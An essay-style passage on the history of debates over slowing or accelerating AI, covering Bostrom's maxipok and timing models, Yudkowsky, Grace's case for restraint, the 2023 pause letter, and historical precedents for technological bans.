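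The length of the delay matters only through its effect on the probabilities. A longer delay, for example, gives researchers more time but is harder to enforce. Someone who accepts maxipok therefore can't object to a delay just because it postpones the benefits. They have to argue that it would fail, that a failure would do more harm than a success would do good, or that nobody would use the time well. These are objections about feasibility, as were Bostrom's own doubts about bans in 2002.

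This also helps explain why he liked the other half of his proposal. Suppose that speeding up protective technology would raise the chance of an okay outcome to 73 percent, and that nobody could undo this by cheating. A delay would then be the better choice only if it had less than about a 13 percent chance of failing, though in practice governments can often do both.

### The interests of people now alive

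In *Astronomical Waste*, nearly all of the lives at stake belong to people who don't exist yet. If people alive today matter more, delay is much worse. Bostrom had noted this in a footnote to the 2002 paper, where he put deaths at 150,000 a day. If much of the future's appeal is that people now alive will be in it, those deaths are part of an existential disaster that has already begun. Even a smooth transition to an advanced civilization would come too late for almost everyone now alive if it took eighty years. He called this a profound problem about value and did not try to solve it.

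At that rate, about 1.1 billion people would die during a twenty-year delay. Their deaths count against the delay only if the technology would have prevented them.

The following year, Bostrom considered *person-affecting* views, on which people's duties are mainly to those who exist or will exist. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy space settlement, extinction would deprive about six billion people of an average of 40 years of life each. Bostrom thought this loss terrible but comparable to those from poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be one important aim among several. If people had even a 1 percent chance of living for billions of years, the stakes would be enormous again. But speed would then matter as well as safety, because people would have to survive until the technology arrived.

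In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to work out the right balance for superintelligence, considering only existing people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would cure ageing. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if

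(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. The result depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

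where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
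|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate speed, and when the initial risk is very high. If research is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

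If a 20 percent launch risk falls 10 percent a year, and other dangers bring a 0.1 percent chance of existential disaster each year (an invented figure), then under maxipok waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the launch risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The right time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent, after roughly 29 years. With the same rate of research, someone who cares only about existing people would launch after eight months, when the risk is still above 18 percent.

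In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found a similar difference. In his model, humanity could reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more. Binder worried that teaching such people better safety techniques would not always reduce existential risk.

Bostrom's earlier and later conclusions are therefore compatible, because he was counting different people's interests. A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) repeats the 2003 result that very long delays can be right from an impersonal standpoint. In a note to the online version, he wrote that he had planned to analyse that standpoint too but had postponed it and might never get to it. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper suggests treating the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics. The right delay would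 then presumably lie between the two answers, depending on how much weight each view gets.

Some readers took the paper as a recommendation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized it under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent under present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he objects partly as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counted.

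Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he offered the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth": move quickly to build the AI, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment. He favors this order because he expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can test the actual system. This supports a late pause under maxipok too, but it is a weaker reason to hurry beforehand, since on an impersonal view an early delay sacrifices almost no value if it does not harm safety.

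He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Computers could keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance dangerously fast afterward. These objections would also worry someone who cares only about the distant future, because each is a reason to think that the pause would fail or that its failure would do harm.

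The conflict between the two groups would be milder if treatments for ageing came before superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence. They would be no more likely to die during that wait than during a wait of less than ten years at present death rates. Speeding up research on ageing could therefore make a long delay acceptable to people who would otherwise oppose it. He considers a breakthrough on ageing more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away.

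### Outcomes that are neither good nor disastrous

Maxipok puts every possible future into one of two groups, but futures within each group may differ a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes this objection with a hypothetical case in which terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and a strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But the government would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the whole future 5 percent less valuable.

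If a future without the government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting it guarantees 95. Maxipok favours the government, although refusing it has the higher expected value. Preventing extinction adds one point, but making the surviving world worse takes away five.

Bostrom had partly anticipated this. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". He thought many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible one, in which case small differences at the start would matter little. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care about it, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

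MacAskill and Assadi also consider the view that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. They reply that suffering seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously from one another. Another possible defence is that the best use of resources is perhaps a thousand times better than any other likely use, so futures without it are nearly worthless by comparison. They are undecided about that, but point out that different groups might divide up space. If only some of those groups used their share in the best way, the future could have anything from almost none to almost all of its possible value.

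These differences would matter less if they faded with time. MacAskill and Assadi think some could last indefinitely, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution forever by copying itself and checking the copies against backups. They think something like this is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They suggest, among other things, postponing such decisions, possibly through international limits on AI, to give people more time to think. This reason for delay falls outside maxipok, because it applies even when delay doesn't change the chance of disaster.

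A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case, replied that most bad arrangements of this kind would leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. The commenter also complained that the critics had replaced Bostrom's rule with a more precise one. That complaint is fair, because a rule of thumb can have some exceptions. But the world government example involves a loss of only 5 percent, and a worldwide delay might require a similar government to enforce it.

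In the earlier example, going ahead gave a 70 percent chance of an okay outcome, and a delay that held gave 75 percent. Suppose the delay holds only under permanent surveillance, which makes every okay future 5 percent worse. A successful delay is then worth 71.25, compared with 70 for going ahead. If a failed delay leaves no surveillance behind, people should attempt the delay only if its chance of failing is below 11 percent, rather than below a third. If the surveillance made every okay future 7 percent worse, the delay would not be worth attempting even if it were certain to hold.

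## How writers on AI risk used the idea to avoid calling for restraint

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats superintelligence as both a danger and a remedy. He ranks a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction, but superintelligence is also the first technology he names as "especially worth promoting". For the next twenty years, most people who worried about advanced AI tried to make it safe and rarely asked anyone to build it more slowly. Differential technological development suited them because they could take the danger seriously and still recommend going ahead, as long as work on safety came first.

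### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually and could choose only when. He thought an early superintelligence could advise governments on policy and would speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the period of vulnerability. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make brain emulation, or *uploading*, much easier, so anyone who wanted the first superintelligence to be an uploaded person had a reason to want nanotechnology first.

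Bostrom made the argument at greater length in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003. He wrote that superintelligence could end disease and poverty and let people live indefinitely. But its builders might design it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might get its goals wrong and produce a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. He still thought people would probably have to take this gamble one day. If they built superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived and it went well, it might remove the danger of nanotechnological war and terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, they would face both dangers in turn. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimize the overall risk.

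Suppose, with invented figures, that nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28 percent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 percent.

Developing superintelligence first therefore lowers the total risk by eight percentage points, but hurrying could easily cancel that benefit. Raising the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 28 percent would be enough. In general, if *n* is the risk from nanotechnology and *s* is the risk from superintelligence without hurrying, developing superintelligence first lowers the total risk by *n* × (1 − *s*). The argument fails if hurrying adds that much risk or more.

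| Risk from nanotechnology | Total if nanotechnology comes first | Total if superintelligence comes first | Extra risk that haste can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 20% | 24 points |
| 10% | 28% | 20% | 8 points |
| 2% | 21.6% | 20% | 1.6 points |

So the argument works only if another serious danger is likely to arrive soon. In 2003 Bostrom thought molecular assemblers were such a danger, but none appeared in the next two decades. Engineered diseases could replace them in the argument, since he expected superintelligence to reduce many other risks too.

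Bostrom also compared only two possibilities. Governments could delay both technologies and still have superintelligence come before nanotechnology. If a twenty-year delay gave researchers time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 12 percent, that would be better than either of the options he compared. In 2002 he had been willing to restrict assemblers by force if necessary, so he could hardly have considered such a delay unthinkable.

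The two halves of his conclusion also conflict. He thought the last stage, from a roughly human-level machine to a superintelligence, might take days rather than years. Programmers would then have little chance to correct a mistake, so they would have to do the careful work beforehand, which takes time. He couldn't resolve the conflict by appealing to the benefits, because in the same year he argued that a small gain in safety was worth even an enormous delay.

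### Yudkowsky's three kinds of strategy

In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) gave a more general reason for preferring acceleration to delay. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which aimed to prevent a disaster from advanced AI. He classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to cooperate | What it can do to a technology |
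|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough talent and money | Speed up a desirable one |
| Majoritarian | Most members of a large group, such as voters or countries | Slow down a dangerous one |
| Unanimous | Practically everyone | Halt one or give it up |

Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than achieving global political change, which can take decades and usually fails. He called unanimous strategies impossible. He therefore advised people to work out how far they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and then ask which they would like to see first.

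His answer resembled Bostrom's. An AI with reliably benevolent goals, which he called *Friendly AI*, would help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help anyone make an AI friendly. However, he wanted *Friendly* AI to come first, and he did not think faster progress in AI was good in itself. For example, he considered faster computers harmful because they reduce the skill needed to build an AI without making it easier to build a friendly one.

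Yudkowsky also expected a "first-mover effect", in which the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence would determine what happened to everyone else. Somebody would have to get Friendly AI right at the first attempt, before anyone built a worse AI. A local strategy, which needs only one group to succeed, was therefore possible in principle, but he admitted that the technical challenge would be extremely difficult.

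His comparison of the effort required is therefore incomplete. A small group can start work on Friendly AI but may have very little chance of finishing first. Slowing a technology is also easier than his classification suggests when only a few organizations can develop it. Persuading three laboratories to wait is nearly a local task, and a year's delay may be useful even if a fourth laboratory eventually catches up.

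Yudkowsky came close to recommending restraint when he worried that researchers would end up with a collection of powerful techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing thirty years of work. He considered neural networks a problem already, because their users could not tell how the networks reached their decisions. Yet he called for more people to work on Friendly AI rather than for less research on neural networks.

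He also doubted Bostrom's exception for uploading. By the time anyone could scan and improve a human brain, researchers would probably have more than enough computing power and knowledge of the mind to build an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird until it could do the work of a Boeing 747, when building the aircraft from scratch would be easier. People who deliberately put off work on Friendly AI while they waited for smarter humans would be in serious trouble if AI came first. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) replied by analogy in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

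### The Singularity Institute's reply to Joy

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) briefly answered Bill Joy's call to restrict dangerous technologies. They wrote that the benefits of well-designed AI, such as eradicating diseases and averting nuclear war, could be as large as the risks. These benefits, and the advantage AI would give whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", so the institute had chosen to promote Friendly AI.

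This dismisses restraint rather quickly. A treaty can be hard to enforce and still delay a technology by several years, and governments can slow research in other ways, such as by funding less of it. The summary doesn't discuss a partial or temporary slowdown. Its authors did want research on international cooperation, partly to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Any agreement that prevented such a race would make the fastest competitors slow down, so they wanted one of the main results of restraint, although they did not list slowing AI among their aims.

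The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had its plan described more bluntly by its leaders in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of their meeting with outside critics. Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it". If another project was about to destroy the world, he had little hope of giving it results that would make its AI safe, because its builders would need to have worked with much greater concern for safety from the start.

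Yudkowsky doubted that other people would be cautious, and his plan relied on their caution as little as possible. But it would work only if a careful project finished before the careless ones, and he proposed nothing to delay them.

### Differential intellectual progress

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, adapted Bostrom's idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They proposed *differential intellectual progress*, which means "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on making AI more capable.

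The new version covers ideas as well as inventions, so a philosopher who clarifies what people value can contribute as much as an engineer. It also no longer mentions delay, and requires only that one kind of work advance faster than the other.

Suppose safety research needs another 30 years at its present rate, and superintelligence is 20 years away. Safety research can finish first if it speeds up by more than half, if capabilities work slows by more than a third, or if some combination of the two happens. The definition favours neither method, but a small institute could hire a few more safety researchers, while it had no obvious way to slow the rest of the field.

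In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik went further towards accepting delay. He was mainly concerned with preventing suffering, and he thought that advancing technology might do more harm than good, with many exceptions. He asked readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology fast enough to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but not as much as ours did over several more centuries, so they would have made the most important decisions with less philosophical understanding and worse political structures.

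What matters is how much wisdom people have gained by the time they reach a given level of technology. Tomasik admitted that slower growth might not help. Prosperity seems to encourage democracy and peace, and a new cold war could slow the economy while speeding up military research. Conditions are also fairly good now and could worsen during a long wait.

Tomasik did not find the usual argument about international competition very convincing. He thought that if the United States slowed its technological growth and China did not, the harm from China's lead would probably be very small compared with the harm from faster technology everywhere. He also thought the United States tended to set the pace in military technology, so an American slowdown would put less pressure on other countries. But he worried about a slowdown that included everyone except the people pursuing the fastest breakthroughs.

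His practical advice was much milder than this analysis, and he did not propose a campaign to slow AI. He recommended supporting philosophy, the social sciences and institutions for cooperation, and suggested his argument was a slight reason to steer a cousin towards physics and philosophy rather than electrical engineering.

Tomasik also summarizes the reasons that Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* (2014) for thinking that faster computers would make AI harder to control:

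- AI might arrive sooner, leaving less time to think and cooperate.
- Programmers could rely more on brute force, which might produce systems that are harder to understand.
- Computing power might build up before anyone had the right software, so that progress would be very abrupt once somebody wrote it.
- More groups could afford to join a race, including extreme ones.

This is a considerable change from 2002, when Bostrom included information technology among the things to pursue "as vigorously as possible". He also no longer called for superintelligence as soon as possible, and wanted the control problem solved first.

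According to Tomasik, Bostrom was sceptical of the popular argument that researchers should advance a dangerous technology now, while it is still weak, so that others take the risks seriously before it becomes powerful. This kind of reasoning can justify any speed, since people who prefer a slower pace can argue that it leaves more time to think.

### People who did propose restraint

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), published first as a MIRI report and later in a journal, shows that proposals for restraint did exist. AGI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, not just a few special tasks. Many of the proposals came from outside the small community around Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

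| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Richard Posner, a judge | A federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival |
| Grant Wilson, a lawyer | A treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit research once experts found enough cause for concern |
| Bill McKibben, an environmentalist | Stop research on AGI |
| Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist | Stop research on AGI, ban more powerful processors and destroy existing ones |

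Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general, despite the difficulties, because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They discussed differential progress in their section on regulation, as something review boards and government funding could both bring about, so they did not see it as an alternative to government control.

They did reject relinquishment, because they knew of no general-purpose technology comparable to AGI that people had successfully given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect success in future. But this is an objection to a permanent ban, and Wilson had proposed a temporary one. Their survey also includes Gwern Branwen's claim that progress in computing depends on a few very expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate. If this is right, restricting the machines would be easier than banning secret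 work on the software they run.

By the mid-2010s, several of these writers accepted that a slower pace would be safer in some respects. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were wary of faster hardware, Tomasik was wary of faster technology in general, and Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation. Not everyone in the field opposed restraint, but people at its centre rarely asked governments to restrict faster chips, even when they agreed that such chips were dangerous.

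### Three explanations

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the possibility of actively slowing it down. She had spent years in this community but warned that she was describing only her own corner of it. She acknowledged that some people thought about differential progress, or about coordinating a slowdown later, when companies were about to deploy dangerous systems, but she thought an open effort to slow AI in the present was missing.

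The simplest explanation is that these writers sincerely thought restraint was impossible. They said so repeatedly, and not only about AI. Drexler had reached a similar conclusion about nanotechnology in 1986, and Bostrom's doubts about bans applied to any profitable technology that people could develop in secret. Someone who only wanted an excuse to build AI would not have needed such a general argument.

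Yudkowsky's later change of mind also fits this explanation. Someone who gives technical work a 20 percent chance of preventing disaster, and a political campaign 5 percent, has good reason to do the technical work. If their estimate for technical work falls to 1 percent, the campaign becomes the better choice, even if politics is no easier than before. Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about technical solutions, and by 2023 he was calling for AI development to stop.

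The writers judged technical and political problems by very different standards. Grace joked that they had been arrogant enough to think they could build a godlike machine and remake the world as a paradise, yet thought it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. They put enormous effort into technical problems that looked enormous, but usually gave up on similarly daunting political problems before working out how hard they were. Grace also suspected that they tended to treat every force as either zero or infinite, so a delay that could not last forever seemed worthless. The Singularity Institute's short reply to Joy is a good example. The belief that restraint would not work was probably sincere, but they had examined it surprisingly little.

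A second explanation is that these writers hoped for the benefits of AI. Many of the early ones were transhumanists. Bostrom began his 2003 discussion of timing with the benefits, and the Singularity Institute put them first in its answer to Joy. Grace had met people who hoped to benefit personally. They thought future generations would be fine if AI arrived later, but that they themselves might die shortly before death became avoidable.

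Bostrom's argument was mainly about minimizing risk, not about the benefits of AI. Yudkowsky gave up hope of early benefits once he came to see the risk as too high. In the 2010 summary, the benefits are both a reason to want AI and a reason to expect countries to break a treaty. It's hard to say how much each reason mattered to the writers. Hope for the benefits may well have made them less curious about how to delay AI, but there is no good evidence that it was the deciding reason they didn't call for restraint.

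Some people also wanted to stay on good terms with AI researchers. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She says that Yudkowsky had worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories. The blogger Scott Alexander had similarly worried that campaigning for slower progress would betray valuable friends who could make sure their companies took safety seriously.

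The evidence for this motive is direct, because people stated it themselves. But it explains the later period much better than the earlier one. In 2006 Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers hardly knew that making AI friendly was a problem, so there was not much of a relationship with them to protect. By 2022 people who worried about AI worked in the leading companies, and some ran them, so they had much more to lose.

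Grace thought it was a mistake to worry that calling for a slowdown would antagonize AI researchers. Many of them were concerned about extinction, so calling for caution would mean cooperating with them. Plenty of people outside the safety community could also ask for a slowdown, even if its members could not risk doing so.

Early on, writers on AI risk probably avoided calling for restraint mainly because they believed it would fail, and partly out of hope. Later, their friendships and jobs gave them another reason not to question that belief.

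### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace rejected the premise that nobody can change the course of technology. She pointed out that people have greatly slowed many valuable technologies, including nuclear power and the genetic modification of humans, because of worries about safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

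Grace also had a broad view of what counts as slowing AI. Her list includes persuading researchers to work on something else, limiting the supply of computers, agreeing in advance on when to pause, and moving money and people from dangerous research to safer research. She connects the last of these with differential technological development. She therefore saw the idea as one way of slowing AI, while others had used it to avoid discussing a slowdown.

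Coordination does not always need a world government. Almost everyone avoids eating sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because they understand that it would be bad for them. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information could achieve much of what a treaty would.

The obvious reply is that a less careful rival will build it anyway. Grace examined this with some simple games. Two sides each decide whether to build, which costs 1 unit. If only one side builds and everyone survives, the builder takes the other's 10 units. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both sides lose everything. The average results for one side are:

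| | Other side does not build | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |
| **Do not build** | 0 | −10 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If the other side builds, building loses 6 and holding back loses 10. If the other side holds back, building loses 1 and holding back loses nothing. So a race is possible, but mutual restraint is also stable, and both sides prefer it.

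With Grace's payoffs, building is the best choice whatever the other side does if the risk of disaster is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, not building is always best, and in between, each side does best by copying the other. But in this game extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the lower threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. Grace reports that the typical AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5 to 10 percent, a range that includes the new threshold. The payoffs are invented, so the match doesn't mean much, but the game shows that competition alone doesn't prove that both sides have to race.

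In a more complicated model, Grace assumed that one side invests everything in speed, that AI without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and that half of the other side's safety work also benefits the racer. With her other assumptions, this led to the even less intuitive result that the second side should put all its effort into safety and let the racer win, because that is better than winning unsafely itself. She stressed that such results depend heavily on the numbers, and made no strong claim that people should slow AI. Her main complaint was that people had dismissed slowing AI without thinking about it properly.

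### The pause letter and the proposed ban

Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to develop shared safety rules, and that research focus on making existing systems safer and easier to understand.

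The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" rejected the premise that restraint is useful only if it is permanent and covers a whole field, and it explicitly did not ask for a pause in AI development in general. Prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, so a public call for restraint did not set all AI researchers against the people worried about safety. But the leading companies did not pause, so the letter did little to show that a voluntary halt was feasible.

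Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believed that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, whoever built it and whatever they intended, so even a careful group could not safely go first.

The earlier calculation changes if superintelligence has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction. Building it before nanotechnology then reduces the total risk only from 99.1 to 99 percent, and the only way to reduce the risk much is not to build superintelligence until someone finds a much safer method. Readers who think the risk is 10 or 20 percent still have to compare the two orders, and have less reason to accept a ban.

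Yudkowsky and Soares also rejected the older claim that nobody can stop a useful technology. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to their book on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that the United States strictly regulates drugs, nuclear power and housing, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. They think most regulation of this sort goes too far, and that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, causes more deaths than it prevents. They consider it absurd that governments can hold back medicine and housing but do nothing about superintelligence, which they believe would kill everyone and so leave nobody to enjoy its benefits.

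The ban they propose is fairly narrow. People could keep using existing chatbots, and research on medical AI could continue with proper oversight if the systems were not dangerously general. Governments would monitor AI chips and large data centres, and might require switches to shut them down in an emergency. Better ways of checking what the chips were doing would allow more kinds of work to continue.

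A ban of this kind relies on advanced AI needing data centres full of specialized chips, which earlier writers did not expect. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and that progress would depend on new insights. Inspectors have a much better chance of finding a data centre than an insight. Bostrom's argument against bans was about technologies that do not need rare materials or large facilities, so it would apply again if someone discovered how to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers.

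Yudkowsky and Soares kept the idea of differential development. They suggest that anyone who fears a ban on advanced AI would slow the world down too much should speed it up elsewhere, by letting people build more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments to improve health, though not experiments on deadly viruses. Like Bostrom's 2002 proposal, this would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, but it adds superintelligence to the technologies to hold back.

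## Can the order of arrival be changed?

Bostrom's proposal rests on the factual claims that bans on profitable technologies probably fail and that people can still influence which technologies come first. These claims are in tension because delaying a technology means banning it for a while. The historical record on bans is mixed, but if every ban failed quickly, people could change the order only by speeding up some technologies.

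### What happened when people held back

The Biological Weapons Convention, Joy's main example of successful relinquishment, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined, but the treaty has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it at the start and then expanded its weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a civilian medical organization. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

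In April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Those governments began to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the deaths and ordered the programme to end. American officials still accuse Russia of keeping part of it.

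Most members seem to have kept their promise, though it is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves. Germs may infect the army using them, and Grace, who lists biological weapons among the technologies people have held back from, adds that maybe they "just aren't useful". The record is alarming for the kind of technology that worried Bostrom most, where one breach could kill everyone, because one of the world's most closely watched countries hid an enormous breach for well over a decade.

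The ban on editing human embryos has held better. In December 2015, scientists at an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it.

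Grace finds this case notable because countries barely pursue the technology, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it and might gain a competitive advantage from it. Their restraint may be weakening, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025. It has survived a breach, but a ban on self-copying machines might not survive one. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, including one born later, and other people could respond before anyone repeated it.

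Biologists are now trying to stop a technology before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. *Mirror bacteria* would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, and that the viruses and other organisms that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack them. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria or fund the attempt unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They said that research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, could continue.

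Some of the signatories had hoped to make mirror cells. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, so they were giving up a long-term ambition rather than an existing business. Drug companies can also make mirror molecules chemically, without mirror bacteria, so in that respect this is an easy case. It is too early to know whether the restraint will hold. But the warning came at the stage when Joy thought people had to act, and it was narrower than anything he proposed.

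Export controls work differently, because the people holding the technology back want to keep it for themselves. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen writes that the United States pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China in 2018, and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. Several people in the industry told him that ASML's lead was enormous, and he guessed that copying its technology might take well over a decade.

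By 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was using older imported machines to make fairly advanced phone chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the restricted machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If the 2030 estimate is right, the controls will have kept China from making the best chips for about ten years, but they also gave it a strong reason to build its own industry.

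A small group can sometimes delay a technology. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues persuaded American scientists to withhold nuclear results that might help Germany, including Enrico Fermi's measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a test on impure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. Grace suggests that journals could copy the method by checking a dangerous result, recording who found it first, and publishing only the fact that it exists. This would have suited the mousepox experiment, whose researchers had an article to publish and were not developing a weapon.

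A pause can also end on schedule. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, they replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. This is a counterexample to the worry that every pause becomes permanent, although the biologists were few, knew one another, and wanted to get back to work.

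### How much the examples prove

Grace's organization, AI Impacts, has tried to study such cases more carefully. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Researchers look for promising cases, then record how much value people gave up and what made them resist. The project includes cases where the decision maker does not believe in the danger, so it would cover an AI company that stopped because of public alarm while privately thinking its product was safe.

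The project can show that people sometimes hold back a technology despite a large potential profit, but not how often, because it searches for cases of restraint. Sandberg's list of inventions that people eventually made has the opposite bias. The values of the technologies on Grace's own list, which includes fracking, gene drives, geoengineering and new recreational drugs, are guesses rather than measurements. Even so, a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology for decades.

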